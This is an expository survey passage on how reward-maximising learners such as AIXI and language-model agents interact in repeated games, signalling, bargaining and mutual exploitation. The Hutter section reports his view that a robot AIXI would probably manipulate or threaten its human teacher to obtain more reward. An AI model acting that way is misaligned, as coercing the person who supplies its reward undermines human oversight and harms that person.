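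The models differ more clearly in the last round, when a player who wants only points has no reason to cooperate because nobody can retaliate. With generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected, as the theory predicts for a reward-maximiser, while Claude 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. If the reputation was bad, it cooperated more often with partners whose faces showed cooperative emotions. De Melo and colleagues point out that an opponent who knew which model it faced could time its own defection accordingly. Their scripted partners followed fixed strategies, so the experiment does not show how the models would fare against a partner that was learning about them at the same time.

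## Communication and conventions

In the games so far, each agent could influence the other only through moves that also changed the rewards. A signal, such as a word or a flag, changes nothing unless someone responds to it. An agent that values only its own reward can socialise only as a means to that reward. It will use signals if they lead to better moves, follow a convention if others do too, and maintain a relationship for as long as doing so increases its reward.

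### Hutter on societies of AIXIs

In his review of the field's first ten years, Hutter imagines AIXI as the brain of a humanoid robot. Its actions drive a loudspeaker and limbs, its observations come from a camera and a microphone, and its reward combines the condition of its battery and body with rewards from a teacher. The robot has to learn language from scratch, and without a teacher it would run out of battery. Hutter cites a proof in his earlier book that AIXI learns to make use of an informative teacher. In his opinion, AIXI would probably also manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more reward.

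In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a virtual world of competing agents whose computing power keeps growing. Agents that seek resources would spread at the expense of the rest, and would limit their hostility only where this served their own interests. He compares this to how economic competition has mostly replaced war, because modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides. He also expects competition to keep raising the agents' intelligence. Since AIXI is the most intelligent agent by his definition, he expects such a world to converge to a society of AIXIs, or of agents that come as close to AIXI as their computing power allows.

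This informal argument has a gap. Hutter's definition ranks agents by their average performance over computable environments, but an environment that contains an AIXI is not computable. AIXI's top rank therefore doesn't show that it would do best among other AIXIs. Hutter leaves open how AIXIs would interact, though he thinks the theory could eventually give a rigorous answer.

### How a signal gets its meaning

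Signals need no new machinery. Hutter's list of open problems, *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), connects two agents by letting each observe the other's actions, while the rules of the game supply the rewards. To add a signal, one can split each action into a move and a signal. The rewards depend only on the moves, but the signal becomes part of what the other agent observes. A signal s then tells that agent something about an event x if it changes the agent's forecast:

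ξ(x | history, s) ≠ ξ(x | history)

The agent's prior may favour some meanings slightly, but only experience can show which one the other agent uses.

The simplest example is a game that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. A fair coin toss picks state 1 or state 2. The sender sees the state and sends signal A or B. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses act 1 or act 2. Both players get 1 if the act matches the state and 0 if it doesn't. Two codes work perfectly. A can mean state 1 and B state 2, or the other way round.

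The players can also "babble", meaning the sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal. They then win half the time. Babbling is also an equilibrium, because the sender gains nothing by choosing signals carefully if the receiver ignores them, and the receiver gains nothing by using signals that are unrelated to the state.

Suppose the sender always uses A for state 1 and B for state 2. The receiver starts by assigning a probability of 1/4 to this code, 1/4 to the opposite code, and 1/2 to the signals being random. It learns the state from the result of each round. The first round rules out the opposite code, and every round halves the probability of random signals relative to the sender's code. After five rounds, the receiver is 94 per cent sure of the right code.

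Learning is less reliable if both players adapt at once. It can fail if the sender and receiver each believe that the other may be following either code or acting at random. In the first round, the state is 1 and, by chance, the sender sends A and the receiver chooses act 2. The sender concludes that A probably means state 2 to the receiver, while the receiver concludes that A probably means state 1 to the sender. Each then switches to the code it thinks the other is using, so they lose the next round whichever state comes up. This second loss rules out the one code each still considered possible, and both decide that the other is acting at random. They will babble forever, although they would have had a perfect code if the receiver had guessed right in the first round.

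If the players could talk beforehand, they would agree on a code. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) point out in *Learning to signal* that the players can also succeed without talking if the sender picks a code and keeps it while the receiver adapts. But they must know in advance which of them should adapt.

A universal learner would not give up on codes so easily, because its prior also covers partners who change their code. Signals also don't directly reduce the sender's payoff, so the sender has a reason to use one code if it thinks the receiver is even slightly more likely to follow that code than the other. Both points make endless babbling less likely, but the convergence theorems in section 3 don't rule it out, because babbling is an equilibrium.

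### Learning to signal by trial and error

Argiento and colleagues prove a stronger result for players who have no beliefs about each other. The sender has an urn for each state, containing balls marked A or B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, containing balls marked 1 or 2. Each urn starts with one ball of each kind. A player chooses by drawing a ball from the relevant urn and putting it back. After a win, each player adds another ball of the kind it drew to that urn. After a loss, the urns stay the same.

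Suppose the state is 1, the sender draws A and the receiver draws 1. The sender's urn for state 1 then contains two A balls and one B ball, and the receiver's urn for signal A contains two balls marked 1 and one marked 2. Their chance of winning the next round rises from 50 per cent to 37/72, or about 51.4 per cent. Argiento and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the proportion of rounds won approaches 100 per cent. Each of the two codes emerges with probability 1/2.

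The proof uses a number that measures how far the players favour one code. Let x₁A be the number of A balls in the sender's urn for state 1, as a fraction of all the sender's balls, and define the other three fractions in the same way. Then

Q = x₁A · x₂B − x₁B · x₂A

Q is zero if the sender's signals don't depend on the state, positive if A tends to mean state 1, and negative if A tends to mean state 2. After the win in the example, Q is (2 × 1 − 1 × 1)/5² = 0.04. When Q is positive, it tends to grow until the players have a perfect code, and when it is negative, it tends to fall until they have the opposite code. Random draws keep Q from staying at zero.

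The theorem requires the two states to be equally likely. If they are not, simulations suggest that the receiver may end up ignoring the signal and always choosing the act that suits the more likely state. If that state comes up 90 per cent of the time, this strategy succeeds in 90 per cent of rounds, and the urn learners are not penalised for the rest.

### Where learning stalls

With three states, three signals and three acts, the players can also settle on a code that works only part of the time. Suppose the sender uses A for both state 1 and state 2, and either B or C for state 3. The receiver responds to A with act 1 or act 2 at random, and to B or C with act 3. They always win in state 3 and half the time in states 1 and 2, for an average of 2/3. If only the sender switches to A, B and C for states 1, 2 and 3, the average falls to 1/2, because the receiver still takes B to mean state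 3.

Argiento and colleagues left open whether urn learners can end up with such a code. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) proved in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that they can. Urn learners have a positive probability of converging to any code in which the states and signals fall into separate groups, each with only one state or only one signal. The proportion of rounds they win is then the number of groups divided by the number of states. The example above has two groups and three states, which gives 2/3.

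*The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (Barrett and Zollman, 2008) reports how often simulated pairs fall short of a perfect code. In 1,000 runs of a million rounds each, 9.6 per cent fell short with three states, 21.9 per cent with four and 59.4 per cent with eight. Even the unsuccessful pairs always did better than chance.

Barrett and Zollman attribute these failures to the learners' inability to forget, since past partial successes keep reinforcing a poor code. In the game with eight states, they tested players who add two balls after a win and remove one after a loss. The share of runs in the highest band of success rose from 40.6 to 88.8 per cent. Other learning rules that let old experience fade also helped.

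AIXI remembers its whole history, but this need not trap it in the same way, because it uses past rounds to judge hypotheses about its partner rather than to strengthen its own habits. It can also plan a switch away from a poor code. In the three-state example, a sender that starts using a separate signal for each state loses 1/6 per round until the receiver adapts, and gains 1/3 per round afterwards. At a discount factor of 0.9, the switch is worthwhile if the receiver adapts within ten rounds. Whether AIXI would try it depends on how probable such a receiver is under its prior. If the receiver is changing its responses at the same time, the two may again fail to coordinate.

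### Cheap talk

In Lewis's game, both players always want the same act, so the sender has no reason to mislead the receiver. Economists call messages "cheap talk" if sending them doesn't itself change the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of cheap talk, which shows how much such messages can convey when the sender's and receiver's interests differ.

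The sender knows a number θ, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. It sends a message, and the receiver then chooses a number y. The receiver wants y to equal θ, but the sender wants y to equal θ + b, where b measures how far their interests differ. Each player's loss is the square of the distance between y and the number it wants.

If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would overstate θ by b. A receiver that noticed this would subtract b, and the sender would then exaggerate more. Exact reports are therefore not an equilibrium, but vague ones can be. If b is 0.1, the sender can report "low" when θ is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The receiver chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. When θ is 0.3, the sender wants the receiver to choose 0.4, which is equally far from both choices. The sender prefers 0.15 when θ is lower and 0.65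 when θ is higher, so it never gains by lying.

An equilibrium that divides the numbers into N ranges exists only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

This allows up to seven ranges when b is 0.01 and up to two when b is 0.1. Once b reaches 0.25, only one range is possible, so the message conveys nothing. Such an uninformative equilibrium, called babbling, exists for every b.

In a single prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate conveys no information by itself. With the payoffs in section 1, one player gets 3 more if the other cooperates, whether the first cooperates or defects, so a player who plans to defect has as much reason to make the promise as one who plans to cooperate. Even if the other player believed the promise, defecting would still be the better reply.

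In the stag hunt, a promise to hunt the stag can work if the other player believes it, because hunting the stag is then best for both. But a player who plans to chase rabbits would also like the other to go for the stag, since the rabbit chaser then gets 3 instead of 2. The other player may therefore doubt the promise. In the battle of the sexes, a message is easier to believe. If she says she is going to the theatre, he has no reason to suspect that she will go to the pub, since they would then miss each other and both get 0. In matching pennies, any information that helps one player hurts the other, so neither has a reason to reveal its move.

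Repeated play can make promises informative, because each player can compare what the other promised with what it did. Suppose an agent cooperates until its partner breaks a promise to cooperate, and then defects forever. The partner does best to keep its promise if its discount factor is at least 1/3, the same threshold as when the agent punishes defection without any promises. The promises themselves add no incentive to cooperate, although an agent can use a reputation for carrying out threats to pressure its partner.

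Talk is more useful for finding a good equilibrium. In Poland and Hutter's experiment, a message explaining the rule of three tit for tat could have shown AIξ how to reach the cooperation it failed to find by exploring. But AIξ would first have had to learn what such messages mean and whether to believe them.

### Conventions among language models

A convention can also spread through a population whose members meet only in pairs. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with groups of 24 agents, all running the same language model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters as a "name". Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt contained the results of the agent's last five interactions and an instruction to maximise its own points,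 but no mention of a wider population.

Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents each settled on a single name by round 15, while Llama 2 groups took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

Some names became the convention more often than others, even where individual agents showed no initial preference. When agents running Llama 3.1 could choose between Q and M, they picked M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first interaction, which is consistent with chance, and 56.3 per cent of the time by their third. This happened because agents responded differently to failing to match with M than with Q. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M went back to M 84.8 per cent of the time, while an agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q went back to Q only 45.1 per cent of the time.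 Testing one agent in isolation would therefore not have revealed which name the group would favour.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other name, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The number varied greatly with the model and the name. It took only one agent in the group of 48 (2 per cent) in one case with Llama 3, but 67 per cent of the group in one case with Llama 2. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker name without any such agents.

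Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the results could equally reflect what the models had absorbed about such experiments from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that agents still have to adapt to the names they encounter during the game. This is a good answer for the choice of name, since an agent can know that such groups reach agreement without knowing which letter its own group will settle on. But the models already understood language, and the prompt explained the rules and the payoffs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about AIXI, which would have to learn all of this from its percepts.

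AIXI also differs from simpler agents in its memory. With two names and these payoffs, an agent that maximises its expected points should switch only if it thinks its next partner is more likely than not to use the new name. An agent that follows the majority of its last five partners can switch much sooner. If a quarter of all partners always use the new name, about 10 per cent of such agents will have met at least three of them in their last five interactions. Those agents switch, which makes the new name more common and leads others to switch too. AIXI remembers every interaction, so a short run of unusual partners would usually affect it less, unless its beliefs led it to expect a lasting change.

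With only two agents, each is the only partner the other meets. If one never changes the name it uses, the other does best to adopt that name, even if it would have preferred a different one.

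## Bargaining over the terms of cooperation

Two agents face a bargaining problem when both prefer several outcomes to disagreement but rank those outcomes differently. Patient agents face one in most repeated games where both can gain from cooperating, because the folk theorem allows many divisions of the gains and gives no criterion for choosing among them.

The battle of the sexes, where meeting gives one of the couple 4 and the other 2, is a simple example. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each goes to their own favourite place with probability 2/3, which leaves the other indifferent between the two places. They meet at the theatre with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 and at the pub with the same probability, so each averages

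(2/9 × 4) + (2/9 × 2) = 4/3

Taking turns gives each player 3. Even a player who always gives way gets 2, so any agreement to meet is better for both than randomising separately.

The disagreement point is what the agents get if they fail to agree. This is usually clear in a contract negotiation, but in a repeated game it depends on how the agents would play after a breakdown. The couple would get 0 each if both kept going to their own favourite place, and 4/3 each if they randomised instead.

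### Nash's solution and a rival

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash asked what a reasonable rule for choosing an outcome would look like. He assumed that the agents can mix the available outcomes in any proportion, and proposed four axioms:

- Efficiency. No available outcome is better for one agent and at least as good for the other.
- Symmetry. If the problem looks the same from both sides, both agents get the same.
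- Scale invariance. Multiplying one agent's rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which outcome the rule chooses.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. Removing outcomes that the rule did not choose doesn't change its choice.

Only one rule satisfies all four. If d₁ and d₂ are the agents' payoffs from disagreement, it picks the payoffs x and y that maximise the product of the two gains:

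(x − d₁) · (y − d₂)

To see why, suppose we rescale the payoffs so that disagreement gives (0, 0) and the outcome with the largest product gives (1, 1). No available pair of payoffs can add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of such a pair with (1, 1) would give a product greater than 1. If every pair adding up to 2 or less were available, the problem would be symmetric, and the first two axioms would select (1, 1). Removing the pairs that are not available leaves (1, 1) in place, so the rule still selects it by the fourth axiom.

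In the battle of the sexes, the couple's payoffs add up to 6 whenever they meet. If she gets x and the disagreement point is (0, 0), the product of their gains is x(6 − x), which is largest at x = 3, so the Nash bargaining solution is (3, 3). Moving the disagreement point to (4/3, 4/3) doesn't change the solution, because the point is still symmetric. But an agent with a better fallback gets a better deal. If she could get 2 on her own and he only 1, the product would be (x − 2)(5 − x), and she would get 3.5 and he 2.5.

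Scale invariance suits learners like AIXI, because their reward signals provide no way to compare one agent's points with the other's. The fourth axiom is more controversial. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that does without it and gives each agent the same fraction of the largest gain that agent could get.

The two rules agree on the original battle of the sexes, where each player could get at most 4 and gets 3. If the pub opens only every second evening, the couple can still take turns, so the Nash solution remains (3, 3). But the most he can get is now 3, while she can still get 4. With disagreement at (0, 0), the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them 6/7 of their maximum, or about 3.43 for her and 2.57 for him, which means spending five evenings in seven at the theatre. He can object that they would never have spent the lost evenings at the pub anyway.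 She can reply that the deal should reflect the fall in his maximum, since hers has not changed.

### When standards of fairness clash

Two capable agents can fail to agree because each applies a reasonable standard that the other doesn't share. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues call this normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). Their simplest example is an uneven battle of the sexes game in which two agents choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert, and each get 0 if they go to different ones.

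| Arrangement | First agent | Second agent | Sum | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Always Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Toss a fair coin that both can see | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

An agent that wants the largest total payoff chooses Bach, and one that wants to maximise the worse-off agent's payoff chooses Stravinsky. The Nash bargaining solution is to toss a coin between the two. This conflict doesn't arise in the ordinary battle of the sexes, because every standard that treats the two agents alike accepts an even split. Standards of fairness can still rule out some outcomes in uneven games. For example, no impartial standard favours payoffs of (1, 11) over (15, 10).

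Stastny and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems that different companies or states train separately and that meet only after deployment. They describe a norm as a way of playing, a rule for detecting departures from it, and a punishment. Suppose the first agent always goes to the Bach concert and punishes any departure by continuing to go there, while the second does the same with Stravinsky. Each policy works perfectly with a partner that follows the same norm, but the two agents together earn 0 in every round.

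Universal learners that converge to equilibrium would not stay in this deadlock forever, because each could gain by joining the other. But they might take a long time to leave it. In the battle of the sexes, suppose that she insists on the theatre and believes that, each evening, he will give in for good with probability h. At a discount factor of 0.9, holding out until he does is worth

4h / (0.1 + 0.9h)

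Giving in for good is worth at most 2, so she does better by holding out if h is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If he thinks the same about her, both hold out and get nothing. Each refusal should make them less confident that the other is about to give in, but the convergence theorems don't limit how many evenings this takes.

Stastny and colleagues propose agents that can follow more than one norm. Suppose the first agent accepts either the largest sum or the largest product, and the second accepts either the largest product or the best result for the worse-off agent. Both accept the largest product, so they can settle on tossing a coin. In experiments with trained agents, this flexibility significantly increased cooperation. Flexibility can't remove the problem completely, because an agent that accepts many norms invites others to insist on the one that suits them best, but accepting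 only a few means failing to agree with more partners.

### Bargaining without a protocol

Most theories of how agents reach an agreement assume a protocol, meaning rules about who makes offers and when. In Ariel Rubinstein's model of 1982, two players divide one point by taking turns to propose a split, and each refusal delays the deal by a round. Let x be the proposer's share. The other player could refuse and get x as the next proposer, which is worth δx today, so it accepts exactly that much. Therefore x = 1 − δx, which gives

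x = 1/(1 + δ)

If both players have a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53 per cent. As the players become more patient, the shares approach an even split, which is the Nash solution. If one player has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.8, the more patient player gets about 71 per cent when it proposes first and 64 per cent when it proposes second.

Two universal learners in a repeated game have no bargaining protocol, so their moves have to serve as offers, refusals and threats. They also don't observe each other's rewards. An agent that doesn't know what a deal is worth to the other can't calculate the Nash bargaining solution, and it may have a reason to hide its own valuation.

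When two bargainers move simultaneously and don't know each other's values, they can miss trades that would benefit both, as in a game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed in 1983. A buyer and a seller each know only what an item is worth to themselves, and both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Both name a price at the same moment. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. In a well-known equilibrium, a buyer with value v offers ⅔v + 1/12 and a seller with value c asks for ⅔c + ¼. If the item is worth 0.7 to the buyer and 0.5 to the seller, the buyer offers 0.55 and the seller asks for 0.58, so they don't trade, although both could have gained. They trade only if the item is worth at least 0.25 more to the buyer than to the seller, and on average they realise about 84 per cent of the possible gains.

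Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if the traders' possible values overlap, no trading rule can bring about every beneficial trade while keeping participation voluntary, giving the traders no reason to lie and needing no outside subsidy. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites this theorem as context for its finding that even the strongest language-model agents it tested missed some of the possible gains from trade.

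### Infra-Bayesian haggling

*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a post that develops an idea from the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, describes learners that start with high demands and lower them when the other player doesn't comply. The learners play an infinitely repeated game and know their own payoffs, but not necessarily each other's.

The agent's hypotheses are partial. Each one is a finite-state machine that lists the moves the other player might make for each state and each action of the agent. It doesn't give probabilities for those moves, so the agent plans for the worst of them. The value of a hypothesis is the most the agent can guarantee itself if the hypothesis is true. For example, "the other player uses tit for tat" has a value of about 3 in the prisoner's dilemma for a patient agent. Another hypothesis, which no observation can refute, allows the other player to do anything. Its value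 in the prisoner's dilemma is 1, because the agent can guarantee that much by always defecting.

The agent then repeats these steps:

1. It discards every hypothesis that its observations have refuted.
2. Among the rest, it finds those with the highest value.
3. It draws one of these at random, in proportion to their prior weights.
4. It follows the best policy for that hypothesis until an observation refutes it.

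The agent therefore always acts on its most optimistic surviving hypothesis. AIXI behaves differently, since it averages over all its hypotheses.

The post proves that such an agent does well if any of its hypotheses is true. As the discount factor approaches 1, the agent gets at least the value of the true hypothesis, however the other player behaves within it. The reason is that a false hypothesis agrees with everything the agent sees until something refutes it. In the meantime, the agent earns roughly what that hypothesis promised, which is at least as much as the true one promises, because the agent would otherwise have chosen the true one. The losses occur in a limited number of rounds. With H hypotheses of at most N states each and a range of R between the highest and lowest payoffs, the agent's shortfall is at most

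3(1 − δ) · H · N² · R

For 100 hypotheses with up to five states in the prisoner's dilemma, the bound on the shortfall is 30,000 × (1 − δ). To guarantee a shortfall below 0.1, the agent would need to be so patient that 1 − δ is less than about 1/300,000. A second proposition covers all hypotheses of this form by letting the agent consider more of them as it becomes more patient.

Both proofs require that the agent can always return to a hypothesis's starting state. An opponent who never forgives a defection makes this impossible.

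The guarantee concerns a single agent, and the account of how two would interact is an informal argument. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent's most optimistic hypothesis is that the other player always cooperates, even with a defector. Defecting would then earn 4, so both agents defect, and the hypothesis fails in the first round. They move on to hypotheses that predict slightly lower payoffs, such as one in which the other player accepts being exploited most of the time. These fail too, and the agents keep lowering their demands.

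Two demands are compatible only if some mixture of outcomes satisfies both. Demands of 3.5 each are incompatible, because the two payoffs never add up to more than 6. Demands of 3 each are compatible, and so are 3.5 and 1.5. According to the post, if the agents have similar priors, their demands will fall at similar rates until both will settle for mutual cooperation. If one agent starts with somewhat fewer ambitious hypotheses, its demand falls faster, and it probably ends up cooperating in some rounds while the other defects. If it has far fewer, it may fall back on the hypothesis that anything can happen. It then defects, and the other agent can do no better than defect too.

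In the battle of the sexes, the post predicts that the agents will divide their evenings between the two places. If both demands start at 4 and fall at the same rate, they become compatible at 3 each, the Nash solution. If her demand has fallen only to 3.5 when his reaches 2.5, she gets the larger share. Haggling has no built-in standard of fairness, so the division depends on how slowly each agent concedes under its prior.

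Besides making compatible demands, the agents must begin cooperating at the same time. The post relies on what it calls password hypotheses, under which the other player will cooperate once the agent has made a particular sequence of moves, for as long as the agent cooperates too. If two agents finish their passwords in the same round, both start cooperating, which confirms both hypotheses. Longer passwords provide many more chances for this to happen. If the agents' hypotheses have up to 20 states and one in ten is a password, there are roughly a million passwords to try but only about 40,000 combinations of timing, so the agents should finish in the same round before they run out of passwords.

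This argument supports a conjecture but doesn't prove it. The conjecture is that agents with enough varied passwords will find the best outcome in games like the stag hunt, where one outcome is best for everyone. A second conjecture, for all two-player games, is that play will settle either close to an efficient outcome or in a pattern where one agent gets only what it can guarantee itself and the other responds as well as it can. With three players, even the informal argument fails, because two of them can lock in a deal that gives them 2 each and the third nothing, although another available deal would have given the three players 3, 3 and 1.

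Unlike universal learners with reflective oracles, haggling agents don't need a common oracle, and their hypotheses can be true of an opponent without describing it completely. But the hypotheses in this version can't express probabilities. An opponent who defects at random in 5 per cent of rounds fits only the hypothesis that anything can happen, so an agent playing against it would eventually give up on cooperation. The post leaves the extension to random behaviour as an open problem.

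### Fair sets and cooperative oracles

A different approach keeps the reflective oracle but changes what the agents want from it. It starts from an informal rule in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Under this rule, an agent should accept less than it considers fair only if the other agent also gets less than that fair outcome would give it.

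Suppose she thinks that 3.5 for her and 2.5 for him is a fair division in the battle of the sexes, while he thinks 3 each is fair. If he always refused her proposal, both would get 0. Under Yudkowsky's rule, he can accept it with probability 0.85. She then gets about 2.98 on average and he gets about 2.13. Both get less than they would under either division, but much more than 0, and she gains nothing by asking for more than he considers fair.

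Scott Garrabrant, working with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, turned this idea into a general procedure in 2017. In *Cooperative Oracles*, each player has a fair set, which is the set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The procedure picks an efficient outcome from the overlap of all the players' fair sets, meaning that no other outcome in the overlap is better for one player and at least as good for the rest.

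The fair sets must overlap for this to work, so Garrabrant restricts them. Whatever the others do, a player must consider at least one response fair. If it considers two responses fair, it must also consider any mixture of them fair. Its set of fair responses must not jump when the others change their behaviour slightly. The proof that these sets overlap uses the same kind of fixed-point theorem as the one used for reflective oracles.

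Garrabrant's examples use a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2. If the first player cooperates with probability p and the second with probability q, their payoffs are

U₁ = 2q − p and U₂ = 2p − q

In the first example, each player rejects any outcome in which the other earns more. The first player therefore requires p ≤ q and the second requires q ≤ p, so only outcomes with p = q are in both fair sets. The efficient outcome among these is full cooperation, which gives each player a payoff of 1.

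In the second example, each player thinks it deserves to cooperate only 90 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates. This would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every point it falls short of 1.1, it wants the other to fall 0.1 points further below 0.8. The two demands are incompatible, but the fair sets still overlap. At the efficient point in the overlap, both players get the same payoff u, which satisfies

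u = 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − u)

Both players then cooperate 77 per cent of the time, and each gets a payoff of about 0.77. Because of their greed, they each get about 0.23 less than they would from full cooperation.

A third example shows that the procedure protects only players who object to exploitation. If the second player always cooperates and considers that fair, every value of p gives an efficient outcome, so the procedure doesn't determine whether the first player cooperates fully or not at all.

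The procedure also has trouble with bystanders. Suppose a jailer has no moves but loses whatever the two prisoners gain. Any improvement for the prisoners then makes the jailer worse off, so every outcome counts as efficient, including mutual defection. A later post in the *Cooperative Oracles* series solves this by ignoring players whose actions don't affect the prisoners. But a reader pointed out that the problem returns if the jailer must give a tiny reward to one prisoner or the other, because the jailer's choice then affects their payoffs. Garrabrant accepted this objection, had no solution, and later wrote that he did not intend to return to the subject.

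The greater limitation for universal learners is that these players don't simply maximise reward. A player that considers only its best responses fair would accept nothing but defection in this game, and two such players would get 0 each. Garrabrant assumes the players already have suitable fair sets, and his procedure doesn't explain why a learner like AIXI would acquire one.

### Two agents who share one machine

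Agents can also bargain over the instructions for a single machine that will act for both. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) analyses this case for two players with different goals and different beliefs about what the machine will observe. Their beliefs differ even though each player knows what the other believes.

A natural proposal is to give each player's goal a fixed weight and have the machine maximise the weighted sum. Critch proves that this is generally inefficient when beliefs differ. An efficient policy chooses, after each history of observations, the action that maximises

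w₁ · P₁(observations) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(observations) · E₂[U₂]

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the players' beliefs gave to what the machine has observed, given its actions. E₁[U₁] and E₂[U₂] are the players' expected utilities, each calculated from that player's own beliefs. Over time, the machine therefore gives more weight to the player whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

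Critch's example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure the robot's camera will show a red tint on the cake, and Bob is 90 per cent sure the tint will be green. If they start with equal weights, a red tint shifts the weights to 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, sharing it scores 20 and giving it all to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets the whole cake. By the same calculation, Bob gets the whole cake if the tint is green.

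Before the robot looks, Alice and Bob both prefer this arrangement to an even split, because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from it instead of 20. They have in effect made a bet, which is attractive only because they disagree so strongly. If each were only 60 per cent sure, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them, and the efficient policy with equal weights would be to share the cake.

The effect can build up over many observations. If Alice gives rain a probability of 0.8 each day and Bob gives it 0.5, three rainy days in a row multiply Alice's weight relative to Bob's by 1.6³, or about 4. If the players have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the policy reduces to the fixed weighted sum that the economist John Harsanyi recommended.

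The formula resembles Bayes' rule, and two universal learners could use it to combine their priors. For two AIXIs that differ only in the programming language behind their simplicity priors, the shift in weight would be limited. If a 20-bit program can translate either language into the other, the probabilities the two agents give any history differ by at most a factor of about a million, so neither agent can lose all its weight.

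Critch points out that the players still have to agree on the starting weights, because a machine that serves only Alice is also efficient. The formula also leaves out what each player would get without a deal. The arrangement needs a machine that carries out its instructions, because Bob would rather cancel the bet once the cake turns out to be red. Two separate agents in a repeated game could honour such bets only if an agent that broke one would lose more in later rounds than it gained immediately.

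### A negotiation tournament between AI agents

A large experiment with language models shows the trade-off between reaching a deal and getting a good one. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiated with every other, in about 120,000 negotiations across three settings. One was the sale of a chair, where the parties could bargain only over the price. The others were a tenancy and a job offer, where both parties could gain by trading concessions on different issues.

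The team had another model, GPT-4.5, score how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth, defined as being friendly, sympathetic and sociable. Warm agents reached deals significantly more often in both kinds of setting. They got less out of each deal than colder agents did, while dominant agents got more. In the tenancy and job negotiations, warm agents still earned more points overall because they made more deals.

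These are correlations across agents that different people designed. The main analysis accounted only for warmth and dominance, so warm instructions may also have been better in other ways. The agents could walk away. They also shared a language and had a description of the situation, so they didn't have to learn from scratch what the other's moves meant.

The tournament provides little evidence about universal learners because its agents followed their authors' instructions and did not revise their policies based on earlier negotiations. It therefore doesn't show whether two learners would demand less of each other over time.

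## Exploitation of one learner by another

An agent can exploit a learner by predicting its next move and choosing the reply that hurts it most, as in matching pennies. The agent can also influence the learner's beliefs so that giving way becomes the learner's best response. In that case the learner may predict its exploiter accurately, and give way because it has correctly learned that the exploiter won't.

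### Predicting the next move

In matching pennies, a player who tosses a fair coin earns an average of 2 per round against any opponent, even one that knows the player's full policy. A player whose moves the opponent can predict has no such guarantee. Suppose the matcher believes that the other player tosses a coin of unknown bias. It forecasts by Laplace's rule and shows the more likely side, or heads if both are equally likely. An opponent who knows this shows tails in round 1. The rule then gives tails a probability of 2/3, so the matcher shows tails in round 2 and the opponent shows heads. The counts are now equal and the cycle repeats, so the matcher earns 0 in every round even though it always expects at least 2.

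This opponent merely alternates, so AIXI would soon start to win. In general, a Bayesian agent that doesn't randomise has a guarantee that depends on its prior. The side it considers likelier has a probability of at least ½, so it expects to earn at least 2. If its forecast is off by d, its true expected reward is still at least 2 − 4d, and a grain of truth limits these errors. If the agent maximises its reward round by round and its prior gives the opponent a weight of w, its expected average over T rounds is at least

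2 − 4√(ln(1/w) / 2T)

For an opponent with a 1,000-bit program and a game of a million rounds, that is about 1.93. A patient agent may accept less for a while if it expects to earn more later.

AIXI is reasonably safe from computable opponents in the long run. In matching pennies, they can't use Nachbar's "evil twin" trick of computing its move and showing the other side of the coin, because its moves aren't computable. An opponent that could compute them would lie outside AIXI's prior and could win every round. If two learners share a reflective oracle and know they are playing matching pennies, each is in the other's prior, so neither can keep outpredicting the other. Choosing each move by flipping a fair coin protects a player against any opponent, starting with the first round.

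FoE, the other learner in Poland and Hutter's experiment, chooses its experts partly at random, but an opponent can still exploit it within a block. The expert in control is a fixed table with four entries. An opponent that knew when the blocks began would learn an entry from each wrong guess, so it would guess wrong at most four times per block. In blocks of 40 rounds, FoE as the matcher would average at most 0.4. Its guarantee would still hold, because every expert on its list would do just as badly in its place.

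### Commitment and reputation

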